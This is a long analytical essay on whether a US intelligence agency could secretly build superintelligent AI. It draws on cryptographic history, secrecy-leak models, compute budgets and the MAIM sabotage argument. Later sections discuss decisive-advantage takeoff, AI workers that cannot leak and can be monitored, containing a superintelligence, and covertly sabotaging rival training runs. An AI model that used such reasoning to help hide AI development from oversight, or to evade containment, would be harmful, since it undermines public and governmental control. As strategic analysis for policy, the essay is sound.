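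By then outsiders had nearly caught up. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman presented the idea of public-key cryptography at a conference in June 1976, and in November they published the same key exchange as Williamson's. In April 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman circulated the method now called RSA, of which Cocks's is a special case. GCHQ's lead was about six and a half years for the general idea and three years and four months for RSA. Williamson wrote down the key exchange only three months before Diffie and Hellman published it, though he may have had the idea a couple of years before they published.

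GCHQ released the story on 1 December 1997, a few days after Ellis died, according to Schneier's *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* (1998). The secret had lasted almost 28 years from Ellis's proof and 24 from Cocks's note. For the last 20 of those years, the mathematics was in textbooks and GCHQ was hiding only that it had discovered it first. The dates come from GCHQ's own papers, but Diffie accepts them, according to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*.

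GCHQ made little of its lead. It shared Cocks's method with allied agencies but decided, correctly in Cocks's view, that it was impractical on the computers of the time. Williamson estimated that agreeing on 1,600 bits of key would take about five minutes on a minicomputer. He also admitted he had "come to doubt the whole theory", because he could not prove the method was secure. Schneier thinks GCHQ never understood what it had. GCHQ also missed a family of public-key schemes that Hellman and Ralph Merkle published soon afterwards, although those turned out to be weak.

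### Differential cryptanalysis

A longer lead involved the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher that IBM designed around 1974 and the US government adopted in 1977 for unclassified data. DES scrambles a message in 16 rounds, using eight lookup tables called S-boxes. IBM published the tables but not its reasons for choosing them. Because the NSA had advised IBM on the design, many people suspected a hidden weakness.

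The tables in fact protected DES against differential cryptanalysis, an attack that outsiders did not know about. The attacker gets the target machine to encrypt pairs of messages that differ in chosen bits. The secret key enters every round, so an attacker who doesn't know it can't follow a single message through the machine. But the same key bits enter both messages in a pair, so they cancel out when the attacker looks only at the difference between the two. Some differences come out of the tables more often than others, so with enough pairs the attacker can deduce parts of the key.

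In *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, Coppersmith (1994) explains that he and the rest of IBM's design team knew about the attack by 1974 and chose the S-boxes to resist it. The attack worked against many other ciphers, and after talking to the NSA, the team kept it secret to preserve the United States' advantage over other countries. He names ten developers and mentions several consultants, so perhaps 15 people at a private company kept the secret, along with the NSA staff who knew.

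Open researchers had parts of the idea in 1988. Sean Murphy published the method in 1990, followed soon afterwards by Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, so the lead was 16 years. The NSA's lead may have been longer, since the date when it first knew of the technique is not public. *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* (Biham and Shamir, 1993) describes an attack on full DES that needs about 140 trillion chosen messages, which shows how well IBM had prepared. Biham and Shamir could break a version with only eight rounds in two minutes on a personal computer.

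Don Coppersmith ended 18 years of silence shortly before Eli Biham and Adi Shamir's book on differential cryptanalysis went to press, when he told them about IBM's earlier work on the technique. They asked whether it was the strongest attack his team had known, and he refused to answer.

The NSA's influence on DES both protected and weakened it. The final key had 56 bits, compared with 128 in IBM's original version. Diffie and Hellman estimated that a $20 million machine could try every key in about a day. An intelligence agency could afford such a machine more easily than a criminal could.

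### Attempts to hold back the outsiders

The NSA noticed that academics were catching up and tried to slow them down. According to the National Research Council, in the late 1970s an NSA employee unofficially warned the main professional body for electrical engineers that a talk by Hellman's group at Stanford might break export law. The group consulted the university's lawyers and gave the talk anyway.

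The agency also used secrecy orders on patent applications. It had one placed on the work of George Davida, a University of Wisconsin professor, but officials later lifted it. Another, in April 1978, stopped the inventors of a voice scrambler called the Phasorphone from selling it. They faced two years in jail and a $10,000 fine if they disobeyed, according to Reason's *Data Privacy*.

In 1980 Adleman applied to the National Science Foundation for a grant that included some cryptography. The NSA offered to take over all funding of unclassified research in the field, which would have let it review every proposal for secrecy. The White House decided that both agencies would keep funding such research. The same year, researchers began sending papers to the NSA before publication under a voluntary scheme. The agency asked for only a few changes, and the National Research Council found no lasting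 effect on academic work.

Exports were easier to control because companies needed licences. Until the mid-1990s the government treated most encryption products with keys longer than 40 bits as munitions. In 1993 the White House also proposed a standard for encrypted phones that would let police recover the keys. The phones would use the Clipper chip, which ran a secret NSA algorithm. Nearly all the written comments on the proposal were hostile, and the government adopted it in 1994 only as a voluntary standard. Few people bought the phones. Officials moved most commercial encryption off the munitions list in 1996 and dropped most of the remaining export limits in 2000.

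These efforts failed mainly because the NSA had little power over people who did not work for it. Academics had other funding and a constitutional right to publish, and some of the best worked in other countries. Banks and software companies wanted strong encryption and were willing to argue for it in Washington. The ideas were also short enough to explain in a talk, and once Hellman had given his, the NSA could no longer keep them secret.

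### Dual EC and Flame

After the NSA lost control of open cryptography, it tried to influence the field from inside. Encryption software needs random numbers that nobody can guess, and the agency designed a generator for them called Dual_EC_DRBG, or Dual EC. The generator depends on two fixed points on a curve, P and Q, both of which the NSA supplied. Anyone who knows the secret number relating P to Q can use one output of the generator to predict all the later ones.

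Outsiders spotted the danger quickly. *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) reports that two people at the company Certicom had found the attack by January 2005, six months after a public workshop on the generator, but apparently did not tell the standards committee. Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft announced it in August 2007. Schneier's *Did NSA Put a Secret Backdoor in New Encryption Standard?* soon repeated the warning for a general audience.

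But nobody outside the agency could prove that the NSA had kept the secret number, and the US standards institute, NIST, left Dual EC in its standard. Dozens of commercial software libraries included the generator, although most experts assumed that nobody used it because it was slow and slightly biased. Reuters reported in December 2013 that the NSA had paid RSA Security $10 million to make Dual EC the default in one of these libraries.

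Three months earlier, newspapers had used Snowden's files to report that the agency had engineered the weakness, and NIST then advised against using the generator, as Route Fifty's *Suspect NIST crypto standard long thought to have a back door* (2013) describes. The agency's influence over committees and its payment to a supplier kept the back door in use for years after experts had publicly described it. The agency had no great mathematical lead in this case.

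Flame, a spying program that security researchers found on computers in the Middle East in May 2012, is better evidence of mathematical skill. Press reports attributed it to the United States and Israel, but neither has confirmed this. Flame spread by posing as a Microsoft update, so its makers had to forge a Microsoft signature. Such a signature covers a short fingerprint of a file, in this case computed with a function called MD5. If somebody can build a harmless file and a harmful one with the same fingerprint, a signature on the first is also valid for the second.

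Marc Stevens, of the Dutch research institute CWI, had helped develop an attack of this kind and at first assumed that Flame's makers had copied it. He found that they had used a new variant, which he said needed "world-class cryptanalysis", according to CWI. They may have started working on the variant before June 2009, when his group released its attack. The slides *Analyzing the MD5 collision in Flame* estimate that the forgery took 10 to 100 times as much work as an earlier public one. It is not known whether Flame's makers had a faster method or simply more computers.

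The cryptographers behind the Flame malware were clearly excellent, but Flame does not show that they were far ahead of open researchers, who had first described its type of cryptanalytic attack in 2007 and used one against web security in 2008. Using the new variant also revealed it. In *Reverse-engineering of the cryptanalytic attack used in the Flame super-malware*, Fillinger and Stevens could work out much of the method from the forged signature alone.

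### Is the NSA 20 to 30 years ahead?

The known dates don't support the claim that the NSA is 20 to 30 years ahead of public research in cryptography and so mostly ignores academics. People sometimes make this claim in online discussions of secret AI projects, and at least one of them said they had worked in cryptography.

| Discovery | Insiders had it | Outsiders published it | Lead | Public learned who was first | Length of secret |
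|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idea of public-key cryptography | January 1970 | June 1976 | 6 years 5 months | December 1997 | Almost 28 years |
| RSA | November 1973 | April 1977 | 3 years 4 months | December 1997 | 24 years |
| Diffie–Hellman key exchange | August 1976 or earlier | November 1976 | 3 months or more | December 1997 | At least 21 years |
| Differential cryptanalysis | 1974 or earlier | 1990 | At least 16 years | About 1992 | At least 18 years |
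| Dual EC back door | 2003 or earlier | August 2007 | About 4 years | September 2013 | About 10 years |
| Flame's attack on MD5 | Perhaps before June 2009 | Similar attack in 2007 | None shown | 2012 | Uncertain |

None of these leads is known to have reached 20 years. Several of the secrets lasted 20 to 30 years, and the forum claim may come from confusing how long a secret was kept with how long the lead lasted. The claim was probably closer to the truth around 1970, when hardly anyone outside government did serious research on codes. The longest lead dates from that period, and no later lead on record is nearly as long.

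The claim about ignoring academics is also doubtful, at least for GCHQ. Cocks learned about RSA by chance, while reading *Scientific American* over lunch. Later, as chief mathematician, he pushed for closer links with universities and set up an institute in Bristol where academics spend half their time on GCHQ's problems. He wanted their ideas because his own staff didn't have time to keep up with the research.

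As with the secret programmes above, the list would not include a lead that is still hidden, and Coppersmith's refusal to answer is a reminder that one could exist. But an agency that could already break everyone's codes would have had less reason to spend years pushing committees towards a weak generator and then pay a company to use it. A back door is also cheaper and quicker than breaking a code, so the agency's effort to get one is evidence against a huge general lead, but not proof.

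### What carries over to AI

A secret lead in cryptography required few people and little equipment. Cocks did his work in one evening without a computer, and IBM's team was small enough to fit in a meeting room. Governments were almost the only employers of cryptographers, so a mathematician who wanted to work on codes had to join them and accept their rules. The work left nothing that a satellite could photograph. GCHQ could easily have kept its secret longer if Cocks had not been due to give a public talk in 1997 and expected awkward questions.

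Training a frontier model takes enormous compute, and most of the people who know how to do it work for companies. An agency might still find a better training method with a small team, and the history of cryptography suggests it could hide that method for decades. But an AI researcher usually has to train a large model to find out whether an idea works at scale, while a person can check Cocks's method with pencil and paper. GCHQ had RSA in 1973 but didn't use it because computers were too slow. An agency with a brilliant AI algorithm but too few chips would be in much the same position.

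The DES case is probably a better comparison for AI than the GCHQ case, because the people who knew the secret worked for a company. The NSA only had to persuade about 15 people there that publishing would harm the country, and the company lost little by staying quiet. The agency didn't have to employ them or make the discovery first. An AI company that found something similar would have more employees to keep quiet and a strong commercial reason to use the discovery in a product, although it would also have its own reasons not to publish the details.

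An agency can read all the open research while publishing nothing. This is a real advantage that takes little effort, and people usually cite it to argue that an agency should always be at least level with everyone else. GCHQ and the NSA had the same advantage after 1976, but there is no known record of them using it to build a long lead. The advantage is probably smaller in AI, because the leading companies now keep many of their training methods secret, and an agency that relied on published papers would be behind them from the start.

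## The theoretical arguments: isolation, lead time and the number of people who know

An agency that hides its AI work cuts itself off from most of the people who could help with it. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed about how much this matters in a June 2011 debate at a private event at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm. They were debating the intelligence explosion, a hypothetical runaway process in which AI systems design better and better AI systems. Yudkowsky argued, and Hanson disputed, that whoever started one would quickly control a much larger share of the world than the pioneers of farming or industry did.

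Hanson reports in his own summary, *Debating Yudkowsky*, that the audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40 before the debate and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards. Twenty fewer people chose a side at the end, so the debate may mainly have made people less sure. Both men were thinking more of small private teams than of spy agencies, but an agency working alone would face the same problem.

### Why isolated projects might fall behind

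Hanson's argument starts from research finding that most of the value of innovation comes from many small improvements. Big ones are rare and usually need lots of small ones to support them. Intelligence covers nearly every mental task, so raising it takes many kinds of improvement. These come from a wide range of users and builders, and teams that share their results can draw on far more improvements than a team working alone. An isolated project therefore falls behind unless it finds a single insight that outweighs everything the others share.

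Most of the disagreement was about how likely such an insight is. Hanson says he would be wrong only if a team found a new design for thinking in general and built an AI with it. That AI would then have to find the next insight faster than all the other teams combined, rebuild itself, and within weeks know more than the rest of the world. He thinks this quite unlikely. Hanson and Yudkowsky had already argued about it on a blog in 2008, and the book of that exchange includes Hanson's post "Shared AI Wins".

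Hanson expected superintelligences to owe most of their ability to vast knowledge and computing resources and little to clever design. That forecast has held up fairly well, since companies have built frontier models by training them on enormous amounts of data and compute. He looks less right about sharing, because the leading companies now keep many of their methods secret and have stayed ahead. But they have millions of users who show them what their models get wrong, while a secret project would have perhaps a few thousand analysts.

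Yudkowsky didn't expect a government to win either. *Lone Genius Bias and Returns on Additional Researchers*, a later forum post, quotes him as saying in the debate that he was "not very afraid of the government". As far as he could tell, nothing happened when governments tried to develop AI. He thought that success depended on choosing excellent researchers and leaving them alone, but that officials want a progress report within two years. He didn't think more staff or computers would make up for this.

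A commenter under that post held nearly the opposite view, that the easiest way to reach human-level AI was to put many people and a lot of computing power to work on it, and that the NSA, China or Google might well succeed with the machines of the late 2040s. The commenter's guess about the method looks better today than Yudkowsky's. This makes a government project more plausible than Yudkowsky thought, but it also means that an agency would need a great deal of hardware, which a few geniuses working quietly could have done without.

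### Would a four-year lead be enough?

In a LessWrong thread about the debate, *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, one commenter objected that Hanson's argument does not apply to states, because a state may start with a large part of the world's research resources and can keep secrets better. According to this commenter, Hanson had called the Manhattan Project a wartime anomaly and pointed out that restrictions on encryption and supercomputers hadn't worked for long. The commenter replied that secrecy was worth much less in those cases than it would be for human-level AI. The secret also might not have to last, because the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States did, and four years would be a very long time for an AI that could speed up its own development.

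Hanson's examples are weaker than they look. Export controls on encryption were meant to stop other people from using ideas they already had, which is harder than hiding one's own discovery. GCHQ kept its version of RSA secret for 24 years, but its lead over outsiders lasted little more than three, and in the commenter's argument the lead is what matters.

The atomic bomb is also a doubtful guide to how long a lead in AI would last. Soviet spies had delivered much of the design by 1945, but the Soviet Union still needed four more years because it had to find uranium and build factories. Someone who steals a trained model's weights needs only enough chips to run it, and the commenter admitted that software is easier to steal. The four years are also counted from when the Americans already had a bomb, so the comparison applies only if the agency builds a superintelligence first.

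Another commenter in the thread suggested how a group could be first without having led all along. In this scenario, AI improves gradually and publicly until machines are about as clever as chimpanzees. The remaining step to human level may be small, as it perhaps was in evolution, in which case a single group could take it in secret. This is probably the most favorable scenario for a secret project, since the agency would get nearly everything it needs from open research. But every other group would have reached the same point, and those with more chips and staff could try more ways of going further.

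### The superintelligence in the NSA's basement

A commenter in the thread also made a claim that people still repeat about the NSA. The commenter wrote that the agency hides its technology so well that most people don't know about it, and that if it developed a superintelligence, the machine would probably stay "chained up in their basement". Elsewhere in the thread, someone cited the NSA as proof that a secretive organisation can get ahead and stay ahead if it is big and rich enough, but added that public collaboration usually wins otherwise.

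The basement comment was probably by Tim Tyler, who posted on the same forum. In his talk *Superintelligence: The Driving Problem*, Tyler uses almost the same phrase when he imagines the NSA keeping such a machine chained up in its "underground basements". He says the agency would have an advantage in hardware, because researchers with supercomputers get the necessary hardware about ten years before researchers with desktops, and governments keep most of their supercomputers in intelligence agencies. But he has trouble imagining the NSA's budget proposal for a superintelligence. He thinks a company is more likely to build one first, most probably a search company, with a stock-market trader the next most likely.

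No evidence could count against the claim as it stands, because anyone who accepts it will take a lack of news about secret AI as a sign of good secrecy. The NSA was also worse at keeping secrets than the commenter thought, as Snowden showed two years later. Calling the machine "chained" assumes that the agency could contain it, and nobody in the thread gave a reason to believe that.

### Bostrom on secret projects

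In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares the length of a project's lead with the length of the takeoff, the time a system needs to get from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If the takeoff lasts days, a lead of a few months is enough for one project to finish before the next one starts. If it lasts decades, rivals have time to copy, steal or catch up. On this view, the four-year lead could be decisive or worth very little, depending on the takeoff.

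Bostrom expected governments to try to nationalise any project on their territory that seemed close to success, and to steal or destroy foreign ones. They could do this only if they noticed the projects. He thought intelligence agencies were not looking very hard at the time, but would probably look harder once respected scientists began to say that superintelligence was near.

He also thought that AI research would be difficult to monitor, because it needed only a personal computer and some of the theory could be done on paper. An ordinary software project could serve as a front, and only skilled people reading its code would discover its purpose. He thought the researchers would be easier to watch, since the most capable ones usually leave a trail of publications and contacts. Personal computers are now far too weak to train a frontier model, but his point about fronts still holds, because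 a data centre that trains a secret model looks much like one that trains a public model.

### How quickly a smaller project falls behind

If compute determines who builds superintelligence first, an isolated project could quickly fall behind. For example, a secret project might start with as much compute as the leading company. If the agency then doubles its compute every year, which is a generous assumption for a hidden budget, while the company's grows fivefold, the ratio of the company's compute to the agency's grows by a factor of 2.5 a year.

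| Years since the start | Secret project's compute | Leading company's compute | Gap | Time behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | none | none |
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 2.5 times | 7 months |
| 2 | 4 | 25 | about 6 times | 14 months |
| 3 | 8 | 125 | about 16 times | 20 months |
| 4 | 16 | 625 | about 39 times | 27 months |

The last column shows how long ago the company had the project's current compute. After two years the project has four times its original compute, which the company had after about ten months, so the project is about fourteen months behind. That is a large lag, but the agency would still have a system that was astonishing not long before.

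Better methods help the agency catch up only if nobody else has them. Suppose that researchers everywhere find improvements that triple what a given amount of compute can do each year. If the agency learns of all of them, the gap after two years is still about sixfold, because the company has them too. If it learns of none and finds none itself, the gap is 56-fold. Reading other people's research therefore keeps the agency from falling behind even faster, but doesn't help it catch up.

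If the project began with a secret method that made its compute ten times as effective, it would stay ahead for about two and a half years. To stay ahead for four years, as long as the American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted, it would need to start with a 39-fold advantage.

The calculation changes most if the agency's AI begins to do the research. Suppose this happens after two years, and the agency's methods become ten times better than everyone else's in the next six months. By then the company has about ten times as much compute as the agency, so the two are level, and the agency pulls ahead if the improvement continues. This is a numerical version of the four-year argument. But at the two-year point the company already has six times as much compute for running AI researchers and testing their ideas, so it is more likely to reach this stage first unless the agency is lucky or much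 more skilled.

The model leaves out one advantage of secrecy. A company uses a large share of its chips to serve customers, while a secret project has no customers to serve. If the company could spare only a sixth of its compute for its biggest training run, an agency using all of its own compute could match that run after two years. The model also ignores the possibility that an agency might obtain the leading company's AI system and build on it.

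### The odds that someone talks

A secret project also has to worry about its own staff. In January 2016 the physicist David Robert Grimes published a formula for this in the journal *PLOS ONE*, in a paper called *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*. He wanted to know whether supposed conspiracies, such as a faked Moon landing, could have stayed secret. If N people know the secret and each has a chance p of exposing it in a given year, the probability L that it has come out after t years is:

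L = 1 − e^(−t × (1 − (1 − p)^N))

The term (1 − p)^N is the chance that all N people keep quiet for a year, so 1 − (1 − p)^N is the chance that at least one doesn't. The rest of the formula adds up that risk over t years.

Grimes estimated p from three scandals that were exposed: PRISM, the Tuskegee study (in which US health officials left black men with syphilis untreated), and the FBI's use of faulty forensic evidence. For each, he took the number of people who could have known and the years until exposure, and in effect treated exposure by that date as an even chance. The lowest estimate, from PRISM, was about 4 in a million per person per year. The FBI case gave about 245 in a million, roughly 60 times as high.

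Three days after the paper appeared, a reader calling themselves nmrqip (2016) pointed out in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* that the formula was wrong when the number of conspirators changed. It applied the current risk to the whole period, so the odds of exposure could fall as conspirators died, even though an exposed secret stays exposed. In March, Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, replaced the formula with one that adds up the risk year by year. The results for groups of constant size did not change. He now found that even for a single past event whose participants gradually die off, the odds of exposure pass 5% within ten years once about 1,328 people are involved.

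For a project that lasts five years with a constant number of people who know its purpose, the formula gives these odds of exposure:

| People who know | At the PRISM rate | At the FBI rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1% | 6% |
| 2,000 | 4% | 86% |
| 30,000 | 44% | 99% |

The two columns are so far apart that we can't use the formula to determine whether 2,000 people could keep such a secret. The result also depends heavily on N, which is hard to count. If all 125,310 people on the Manhattan Project at its peak had known about the bomb, the chance of exposure within three years would be 70% at the PRISM rate. Wellerstein guesses that only 1% knew the project's goal, and counting only them lowers the chance to 1.5%.

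The PRISM rate has the same problem, because Grimes used 30,000 people, roughly the NSA's whole staff, though far fewer can have known about the programme. If 3,000 knew, the rate per person was ten times as high, and a project with 2,000 informed staff would have about a one in three chance of exposure in five years. Stellar Wind also suggests that the PRISM rate is too low. Roughly 3,000 people were cleared for it and it came out within four years, but the formula gives only a 5% chance of that happening.

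Three cases are very few, and all three are secrets that failed. The philosopher Kurtis Hagen, in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, calls the study "seriously flawed in multiple ways". Grimes also assumes that people decide independently whether to talk. In practice, colleagues share loyalties and doubts, so one alarming test result could turn a whole team into potential leakers at once. The formula also has no term for discovery by outsiders, such as foreign spies, satellites or burglars, although a burglary led reporters to the *Glomar Explorer*.

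A project could also be exposed and still succeed. The Manhattan Project only had to stay secret until the bomb was ready, and a superintelligence project might stop needing secrecy once it had its system.

### Could AI workers replace the people who know?

Some people who expect an intelligence explosion think it could happen in secret, because a handful of senior scientists would direct thousands of AI systems that do most of the research and engineering. An AI worker can't go home, meet a journalist or defect. Its operators can read everything it writes, question it as often as they like and delete its memory. They could also use AI to watch the remaining humans, identify likely whistleblowers and keep them off sensitive work. Proponents usually describe a company, but an agency would have more practice with such measures.

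If AI workers cut the number of informed people from 2,000 to 50, the chance of exposure over five years falls from 4% to 0.1% at the PRISM rate, and from 86% to 6% at the FBI rate. These figures apply only if the team is small from the beginning, and an agency can't replace its researchers with AI until it has AI good enough to do their jobs. If it needs 2,000 people for four years and 50 in the fifth, the corrected formula gives about 3% at the PRISM rate, only slightly below 4%. Even that is too low, because the people who leave in the fourth year still know what they worked on. The argument is therefore much stronger for an agency that gets a capable model from a company and never needs a big research staff.

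Sceptics also argue that training the best models may require feedback from large numbers of customers, which a hidden system would not have. Others could still see the chips and the electricity use, however few people worked in the building. Foreign intelligence services, above all China's, would probably find out anyway. A newer version of Hanson's doubt is that a small lead is not worth much if cheap public models can do most of what the secret one does, and that if a sudden jump is possible, the biggest companies are the most likely to make it.

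Proponents have fair answers to some of these objections. Most of the construction would happen before the intelligence explosion began, and the data centres would look the same whether they were serving customers or running automated AI researchers. A project that lasts a few months could be over before outsiders worked out what was happening. A government can also pay for such a project without investors, who usually want to see a popular product.

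A whistleblower might not be believed. People have heard so many exaggerated claims about AI that a message saying the intelligence explosion has started would sound like another one. To convince anyone, a whistleblower would probably need to leak records of the system at work or many internal messages, which takes more planning and carries more risk than a phone call. An agency could also spread false rumours of breakthroughs so that people would ignore a true report. Grimes's formula counts a secret as exposed when someone talks, but talking might not be enough to expose this one.

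The AI workers are a possible weakness. The scheme works only if they do what their operators want and nobody steals them, so an agency that relied on them would replace part of its secrecy problem with a containment problem.

### Sabotage as a reason to hide

Rival states may also try to sabotage the project. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang make this argument in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that if a state bidding for AI dominance loses control of its system, everyone is in danger. If it keeps control, it may become strong enough to do what it likes to other states. Its rivals lose in either case, so a rival that sees the bid has good reason to wreck it before the system is finished.

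Hendrycks and colleagues call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, in which neither side dared to launch a nuclear attack because the other would answer in kind. Under MAIM, no state would dare to seek AI dominance because the others would sabotage the attempt. They could covertly interfere with a training run, launch a cyberattack on a data centre or, at the extreme, bomb it. Hendrycks and colleagues think such sabotage is relatively easy and that MAIM already describes the AI powers' position.

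This threat works only against projects that rivals can see, so a government that still wants dominance has a strong reason to hide its project from foreign states. That is the kind of concealment the American record supports least. The government might do better to leave its data centres in view and hide only its models' capabilities, which are easier to keep secret.

Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make their data centres more transparent, agree on escalation steps and keep AI infrastructure away from cities. They also class monitoring rival projects and choosing a threshold for acting as "wicked" problems, which have no clean technical solution. Secrecy makes both harder. A rival that knows it may be missing something could strike on weaker evidence, and might hit a harmless project. A rival that discovers a hidden complex will probably assume the worst, since a state with nothing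 to fear from inspection had less reason to hide it.

Sabotage can be secret too. A foreign service that had broken into the project's computers could spoil one training run after another. The agency's engineers would see only that their models kept turning out worse than expected, and they could not easily ask outsiders whether they had had the same problem.

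## Money, chips, power and staff: what the agencies have and what a frontier project needs

The earlier calculation of how a smaller project falls behind assumed that the secret project would start with as much compute as the leading company. No public evidence suggests that a US intelligence agency had nearly that much in 2026. The agencies have plenty of money, and copying the biggest training run of early 2025 would take only a small part of it. Chips, electricity and experienced researchers would be harder to get.

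### What the agencies can spend

The United States funds intelligence through two budgets. The National Intelligence Program pays for all of the CIA and the office of the Director of National Intelligence, and for the strategic work of agencies within larger departments, such as the NSA, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The Military Intelligence Program pays for the intelligence the armed forces need for their own operations. Officials may also use Military Intelligence Program money to expand systems that belong to the national program, so both budgets could help pay for an expensive machine at the NSA.

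Congress gave the national intelligence programme $78.1 billion for fiscal 2026, which ended in September, according to ExecutiveGov's *ODNI Discloses $78.1B in FY2026 Intelligence Appropriations*. The military intelligence programme got $30.9 billion, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW Discloses $31B FY26 Military Intelligence Program Budget*, bringing the total to $109.0 billion.

The agencies have requested much more money for fiscal 2027, including $81.9 billion for the national programme and $50.0 billion for the military one. The military figure comes from the *Fiscal Year 2027 Military Intelligence Program Budget Request*, published by the Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself. It is 62% more than the military programme received for 2026, and the department will not publish any details of where the extra $19 billion would go. An increase of that size could hide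 a large computing project, but it could also be for drones, sensors and ordinary software. Congress may not approve the full amount, since it gave the military programme $2.7 billion less than requested last time.

The NSA's share is secret. The last good figures come from the agencies' fiscal 2013 budget request, which Snowden leaked. It totalled $52.6 billion, including $14.7 billion for the CIA and $10.8 billion for the NSA, according to Dark Reading (2013). The Federation of American Scientists (2013) noted that outsiders had already estimated the NSA's budget fairly accurately, at about $10 billion, without knowing how it was divided. If the NSA still gets about a fifth of the national programme, it has roughly $16 billion a year, but that is only a guess. Most of the money already pays for staff, listening stations and existing computers.

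### Computing sites and classified clouds

The NSA's best-known computing site is in Bluffdale, Utah. It cost $1.2 billion and needs 65 megawatts (MW) of electricity, about as much as 65,000 homes, according to KCUR (2013). The agency would not say how many servers were in its four halls.

In May 2013 the NSA also began building a supercomputing centre at its headquarters in Fort Meade, Maryland, which it planned to finish in 2016, according to the NSA's *Groundbreaking Ceremony Held for Computing Center* (2013). Data Center Knowledge's *NSA Building $860 Million Data Center in Maryland* reports that the centre was to have 60 MW of power and cost $860 million, and that up to 6,000 people would work on its construction and development.

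The two sites have 125 MW between them. These figures are old, and the agency may have expanded the sites or built others since. But more power can be hard to get. Fort Meade had been short of it since 2006, when the NSA reached the limit of what the local grid could supply, according to Data Center Knowledge's *NSA Plans $1.6 Billion Utah Data Center*.

The agencies also rent computing capacity. In 2014 Amazon opened a cloud region for Top Secret work, a set of data centres with no connection to the internet. It has since added a second Top Secret region and two regions for Secret material. In November 2025 the company announced that it would spend up to $50 billion on AI and supercomputing capacity for the US government, starting construction in 2026. The new data centres would add nearly 1.3 gigawatts (GW), about 20 times the power of the Utah site.

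Amazon did not say how the total is divided between its classified regions and GovCloud, which handles sensitive but unclassified work for many government customers, so it is unclear how much of it an intelligence agency could use. Still, the company says the new centres will let agencies train and customise models. An agency could therefore rent a large part of what it needs from a supplier that already stores its secrets, instead of building its own data centre. But Amazon's staff would know that some customer was using an enormous number of chips, even if they did not know why.

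The agencies are currently short of chips. Key4Biz's *Chip AI, la Casa Bianca prepara 9 miliardi per l'intelligence*, relaying a *New York Times* report from May 2026, says the CIA and the NSA lacked the advanced Nvidia hardware to test or run the newest commercial models on their classified networks. The White House had approved a secret request for $9 billion to buy more. Even if Congress approved the request immediately, Amazon and other suppliers would need a long time to build classified data centres with enough electricity and liquid cooling.

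This is probably the best single piece of evidence on hardware. Officials who had a huge hidden AI cluster would have less need to ask for $9 billion to run other people's models. It isn't proof, because a compartmented project might not share its chips with ordinary analysts, and a shortage would also be a plausible cover story. But the bottlenecks in the report are physical, so a secret project would face them too.

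A larger sum may come from outside the intelligence budget. The Pentagon has requested $29.5 billion for its AI Arsenal initiative in fiscal 2027, Edwards (2026) reports in *Pentagon Seeks Nearly $30B for AI Supercomputing Modernization*. The money would pay for government-owned AI supercomputers, highly secure data centres, and an investment fund for energy, manufacturing and communications. The request is public and covers the whole department, but some of the machines could later be used for secret work.

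### What the companies have

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion in capital spending for 2026, 77% more than the year before, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. Some of this pays for warehouses and ordinary servers. Fortune reported in July that Amazon had since raised its plan to about $220 billion. That is twice what the United States spends on all its intelligence agencies.

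The largest AI data centre in operation is xAI's Colossus 2, at about 946 MW, according to a September 2026 ranking by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the growth of AI. Its computing power can be estimated by comparison with another site. Epoch AI's *QTS Eagle Mountain* (2026) describes a data centre under construction in Utah, a short drive from the NSA's, that Meta may use. Epoch AI projects that by the third quarter of 2027 the site will have 304 MW and the equivalent of 347,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip commonly used as a unit of computing power. At the same ratio, Colossus 2 would have roughly a million H100-equivalents.

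Companies now publish little about how much compute they use for training, so the figures are outside estimates. The usual unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get* (Berg and Ho, 2025) lists the training run for xAI's Grok 3 as the largest known in July 2025, at around 4 × 10^26 FLOP.

| | Intelligence agencies | Frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
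| Money | $109.0 billion for all US intelligence, fiscal 2026 | About $725 billion of capital spending at four companies, 2026 |
| One organisation | NSA: $10.8 billion in fiscal 2013, perhaps $16 billion now | Amazon: about $220 billion of capital spending, 2026 |
| Largest known site | NSA in Utah: 65 MW | Colossus 2: about 946 MW |
| Capacity on the way | Amazon's 1.3 GW, for the whole federal government | 304 MW at Eagle Mountain, among many others |
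| Chips | $9 billion request, enough for perhaps 200,000 to 270,000 H100-equivalents | Roughly a million H100-equivalents at Colossus 2 |
| Largest training run | None public | About 4 × 10^26 FLOP by mid-2025, perhaps 3 × 10^27 FLOP possible in 2026 |

### What 100,000 chips would cost and do

Suppose the NSA wanted to match the best training runs of early 2025, and bought 100,000 H100s to do it. Each chip can do about 990 trillion operations a second at the precision that developers commonly use for training. In practice it spends much of its time waiting for data from memory or from other chips, so 40% of that speed is a reasonable assumption. There are 8.64 million seconds in 100 days, so the run comes to:

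100,000 × 9.9 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 3.4 × 10^26 FLOP

That is about 85% of the estimate for Grok 3 and 16 times the compute behind GPT-4, the leading model of 2023.

Berg and Ho assume that a server with eight H100s uses 10,200 watts, so the cluster would draw about 130 MW, or 140 MW with cooling. This is slightly more than the Utah and Fort Meade sites have combined, and both sites are presumably already in use. The electricity would be cheap, costing about $27 million for 100 days at $80 per megawatt-hour.

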